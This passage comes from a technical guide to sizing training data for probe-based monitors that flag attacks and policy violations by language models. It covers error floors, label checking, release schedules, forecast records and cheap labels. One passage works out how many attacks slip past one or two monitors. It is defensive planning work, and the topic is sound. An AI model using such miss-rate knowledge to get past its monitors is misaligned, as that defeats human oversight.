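| A different monitored model | The team trains the same probe on another model | The curve levels off lower |
| A second monitor | The team compares the attacks that each monitor misses | Few attacks get past both |
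| A lower target | The team prices the misses and false alarms at the current error | The cost is tolerable, or nothing else helps |

The team should start by comparing training error with test error, using results it already has. As the dataset grows, test error falls towards the floor, while training error rises towards it because the probe can no longer fit every example. Mohr and van Rijn describe a 1994 method that estimates the floor as the midpoint of the two. If training error is 6% and test error is 12%, the floor is around 9%. More data may then be enough to reach a target of 10%, but a target of 5% would need a different approach.

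The method works only once the probe no longer fits its training examples perfectly. A probe with 3,584 weights may need many thousands of labels to reach that point. Until then, a large gap between the two errors is mainly a reason to tune the penalty.

Changing the layer or design comes next, because it needs only computation. For each last-token probe, Wu and Wei searched at least five layers and eight penalty strengths. Mohr and van Rijn advise collecting new features instead of new examples when performance is already close to the limit set by noise in the data. For a probe, new features could come from other layers, more tokens, or another model.

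Checking the labels is also quick. If a probe gets 80 of 1,000 test cases wrong and experts find that 35 of those labels were mistaken, the true error is closer to 4.5% than to 8%. The experts also need to check a random sample of test cases, because the probe may have agreed with some wrong labels. Wu and Wei suspect noisy labels on their policy-violation task, where their floor law fitted worse than on any other task. Those labels came from a mixture of human votes, category lists and language-model judges.

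A second monitor helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. If two monitors each miss 20% of attacks independently, only 4% get past both. If they share most of their misses, 15% might get past both. Their false alarms also add up, so each monitor may need a stricter threshold to keep total false alarms within the limit.

### Fitting data collection into a release schedule

Labelling takes time as well as money. Suppose five experts each label 60 conversations an hour. The single purchase of 47,000 labels would take them about four weeks. The two-round plan would take a little over two weeks if the first batch is enough and about six weeks if it isn't, plus the time to retrain and test. The team has to start labelling at least that long before the release, when the final model may not exist yet.

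A team can start with smaller models from the same family. Wu and Wei found that forecasts for the next larger Qwen2.5 model improved as they added sizes. With three sizes, 7 of 12 forecasts of the error at a million labels were within 0.02, and with six, 10 of 12 were. The team can also use the smaller models to check whether the law fits a new task. If their errors are scattered widely around the fitted line, the team should not trust the line for the larger model.

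Earlier versions of the same model are useful too, but probe error measured on them may overestimate the final model's. Wu and Wei found that probe error falls as pretraining goes on. On OLMo-3 models it fell further with instruction training, and all of that further drop came in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning. If that holds for other models, a team could measure its learning curve after that stage instead of waiting for training to finish. On two later Qwen models, however, the error after instruction training was about 0.005 higher than the trend for base models predicted.

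When the team remeasures a few anchors after the monitored model changes, it should use the same test set. If the new errors are within the range it forecast, it can keep its plan. Otherwise it should measure the whole curve again and refit. The team also needs a new curve if the policy, test set or probe design changes, even if the model hasn't.

### Keeping records

The team should write down each forecast before it buys the data. In their tests, Wu and Wei likewise recorded the prediction for each larger model before they measured it. The record should contain the model version, the layer and probe settings, the score from every training run, the version of the test set, the false-positive rate, and the formula and weights used in the fit. It should also give the forecast as a distribution, for example the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the amount of data required, along with the chance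 that the target is unreachable.

Once the team has retrained the model, it can compare the predicted error with the measured error. Finding how much data was needed to reach the target is harder. If the model reached the target, the team can train on subsets of the new data to find the smallest size that still reaches it. If the model missed, the team knows only that it needed more data than it collected, and should record the amount collected as a lower bound. Leaving out the misses would make past forecasts seem to overestimate the data needed, and the team would collect too little next time.

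After several projects, the team can check whether the true requirement fell below the forecast's 90% point about nine times in ten. It can also divide each true requirement by its median forecast and take the standard deviation of the logarithms of these ratios. This standard deviation can replace the assumed ln 2 in the purchasing rule, although an estimate from ten forecasts is uncertain by about a quarter. If a project missed its target and its true requirement is unknown, the team has only a lower bound for it and needs a statistical method that accepts lower bounds.

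### When labels are cheap

If labels cost little, the team can skip most of this planning and buy far more than it expects to need. With the same forecast and penalty as before, but labels at one cent each, the one-round rule gives about 153,000 labels, which cost about $1,500 and provide a 99.8% chance of success. At a tenth of a cent, roughly what a language model charged per label in the German TikTok study, the rule gives about 230,000 labels for $230. An engineer's time to fit and check a learning curve would cost more than that. The team can also reuse the labelled texts for later models, spreading their cost over several releases.

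The team still needs a few anchors, because extra data can't lower the learning curve's floor or correct systematic labelling mistakes. Storage can also become a problem. A probe that reads all layers of a seven-billion-parameter model uses about 100,000 numbers per token, so saving the activations for 230,000 conversations of 500 tokens each would take about 23 terabytes at two bytes per number. The team can avoid storing the activations by recomputing them during training.

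European data protection law also limits the use of real users' conversations, because it allows organisations to process only the personal data necessary for their purpose. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (2021) interprets this requirement in terms of performance. It proposes a system that refits a piecewise power law as data arrives and stops collection when the predicted gain from more data is small. A team that collects users' conversations can therefore use a learning curve to help justify the data it collects, even when the labels are almost free.
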